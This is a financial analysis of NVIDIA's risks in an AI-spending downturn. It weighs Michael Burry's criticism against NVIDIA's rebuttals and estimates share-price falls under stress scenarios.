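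The test also excludes NVIDIA's investments. In July, NVIDIA held $99 billion of shares in other companies, many of them customers or other companies in the AI business. Gains on its shareholdings made up 17% of its pre-tax profit in the previous six months. If the shares lost 60% of their value, NVIDIA would record a loss of $59 billion. The loss would not reduce operating income or require NVIDIA to pay anyone, but the shares would raise less money if NVIDIA needed to sell them.

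Customers also owed NVIDIA $63 billion. Five direct customers owed 70% of that, and the largest owed about $14 billion. NVIDIA lets some buyers with good credit ratings pay between 90 days and a year after delivery. Most of these debts are probably safe, but if one large server maker defaulted, it could cost NVIDIA billions.

NVIDIA's newest financing plan could add to its exposure. In August 2026 it signed preliminary agreements with several large investors who aim to provide more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure. NVIDIA may promise to cover part of the loss on some projects if the used equipment is worth less than expected. It would then have to pay when used GPUs were cheap and new ones were hard to sell. The added risk is small so far because, according to *Michael Burry stichelt* (2026), none of the money had reached NVIDIA's customers three months after the signing.

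Several of these losses could happen at the same time. If revenue stayed at half its October level for a year, with a margin of 64.9%, operating income would be about $114 billion. A $72 billion write-off of supplies and a $59 billion loss on shares would turn that into a pre-tax loss of $17 billion, before any payments on NVIDIA's guarantees. The company could survive such a year, since the loss on shares would use no cash and the supply payments would be spread over several years. But it could report a loss even if its revenue were no lower than a year earlier.

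### Michael Burry's case against NVIDIA

The best-known critic is Michael Burry, the investor famous for betting against the US housing market before the 2008 crisis. His dispute with NVIDIA became public in November 2025, when the company sent Wall Street analysts a memo answering his claims, as Bloomberg's *Burry Defends His Nvidia Criticism as Company Pushes Back* (2025) reported. His hedge fund had bet that NVIDIA's shares would fall, and he sells a newsletter, so he has reasons to sound alarming.

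Burry argues that NVIDIA sells to a small group of buyers whose demand comes from "a training and benchmarking phase that will not last", according to the Miami Herald. He compares the effect on NVIDIA's orders to a bullwhip, as Lee and colleagues did for other supply chains. NVIDIA doesn't report chips used for training separately from those used to serve customers, so outsiders can't properly test his claim about where the demand comes from. The rapid growth in the number of tokens processed suggests that people are using AI products, but the AI laboratories' sales are still small compared with the industry's spending on equipment.

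His argument about supply commitments has become stronger since early 2026, when NVIDIA owed $95.2 billion and he called this a deliberate change in how it did business. "This is not business as usual. This is risk," he wrote, as Webull reported. The total has since quadrupled. Before he resigned, even Huang had apparently started to doubt that the buying could continue at this pace, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market*. The article also notes that the purchases keep manufacturing capacity from competitors, so they help NVIDIA as long as demand lasts.

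Michael Burry has so far been wrong about how fast AI chips lose their value, though a glut of chips could still prove him right. He claimed that large technology companies were hiding $176 billion of depreciation by overestimating how long their servers would last. Duprey (2026) argues in *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast* that the rents people pay for older chips are evidence against Burry's claim.

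By November 2026, Burry saw the main threat to NVIDIA in how its customers pay for their chips, according to *Michael Burry Says Nvidia's Biggest Problem Isn't Jensen Huang* (Duprey, 2026). This is his most persuasive argument, because a neocloud that can't borrow has to stop buying chips even if its existing GPUs are fully rented out. NVIDIA could therefore lose sales without any fall in AI use. Hyperscalers, which account for about half of NVIDIA's revenue, are less vulnerable.

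### The case that NVIDIA is safe

NVIDIA makes the fullest case that its exposure is limited. In a November 2025 memo, it said that customers still made heavy use of A100 chips from 2020, that its investments were a small fraction of revenue, and that AI startups raised most of their money from other sources, according to The American Bazaar. The claim about A100s has held up well, but NVIDIA's investments are no longer a small fraction of revenue. It spent $42.4 billion on shares in the six months to July 2026, equal to 24% of its revenue, up from $1.2 billion, or 1.4%, in the same months of 2025.

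The company also points out that it can't make enough chips. Martin (2026), in *What Nvidia’s Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania*, calculates that supply could fall short of demand by about $100 billion next year. If so, NVIDIA could lose $100 billion of orders without losing any sales. But some over-ordering is likely in a shortage. NVIDIA's latest forecast implies revenue of about $740 billion in fiscal 2028, so demand would be about $840 billion. If customers had overstated their needs by 14%, the gap would disappear.

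NVIDIA's growth forecast is reassuring about the near future, but it doesn't rule out a sudden change in demand. Gerut reported that in August 2026 NVIDIA forecast growth of 70% for fiscal 2028, when analysts expected 44%. NVIDIA has since raised its forecast. Its managers know far more about customers' plans than outsiders do, but they didn't foresee either of the earlier gluts.

Kerravala, by contrast, thinks NVIDIA's real protection is the systems, software and supply chain it has built around its chips, which would be hard for a competitor to copy. Hyperscalers put Vera Rubin into production in about a month, half the time they needed for the previous generation, and NVIDIA has planned its products through 2028. This is good evidence that it can keep its customers and manage without Huang. But Cisco also remained the leading maker of routers after 2000, and it still lost more than a third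 of its quarterly revenue when customers stopped expanding.

### A surviving company and losing shareholders

Burry's position is close to the view that NVIDIA would survive an AI slump but its shareholders would lose heavily. "I am not claiming Nvidia is Enron. It is clearly Cisco," he wrote. Enron was an energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud. Cisco stayed in business, but its shareholders lost most of their money.

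The stress test supports the first half of this view. Revenue would have to fall by about two-thirds and stay that low for two years before payments to suppliers and operating expenses used up everything NVIDIA took in. NVIDIA could also stop buying back shares and borrow more. This reasoning relies on NVIDIA's published accounts, and the SEC is still investigating possible accounting issues.

NVIDIA's shareholders could lose as much as Cisco's did, depending partly on how much they paid for each dollar of profit. At its peak, Cisco was worth about 210 times its annual net income. NVIDIA paid an average of $209 for the shares it bought back in the July quarter, which would value the company at about $5.0 trillion, or 21 times that quarter's annualized net income. Most of the loss for Cisco's shareholders came from a fall in this multiple. NVIDIA's shareholders have much less to lose from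 such a fall, but the company's profits could drop a lot.

The next table starts from a value of 21 times profit and assumes that profit falls as far as operating income does in the stress test.

| Case | Fall in profit | Fall in share price at 21 times profit | Fall in share price at 15 times profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the revenue, same margin | 56% | 56% | 69% |
| Same number of chips at half the price | 75% | 75% | 82% |

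The worst of these outcomes is about as bad as Cisco's. The shares might fall less if investors expected a recovery, because they would pay more for each dollar of temporarily low profit. But write-offs and investment losses would lower profit further.

NVIDIA made a profit in every year of the past decade, but its shares fell by more than half in late 2018 and by about two-thirds between November 2021 and October 2022, when other technology shares were also falling. Both times, they passed their old peak within about a year and a half. The second recovery was mainly due to AI, which brought in more new revenue within months than mining ever had.
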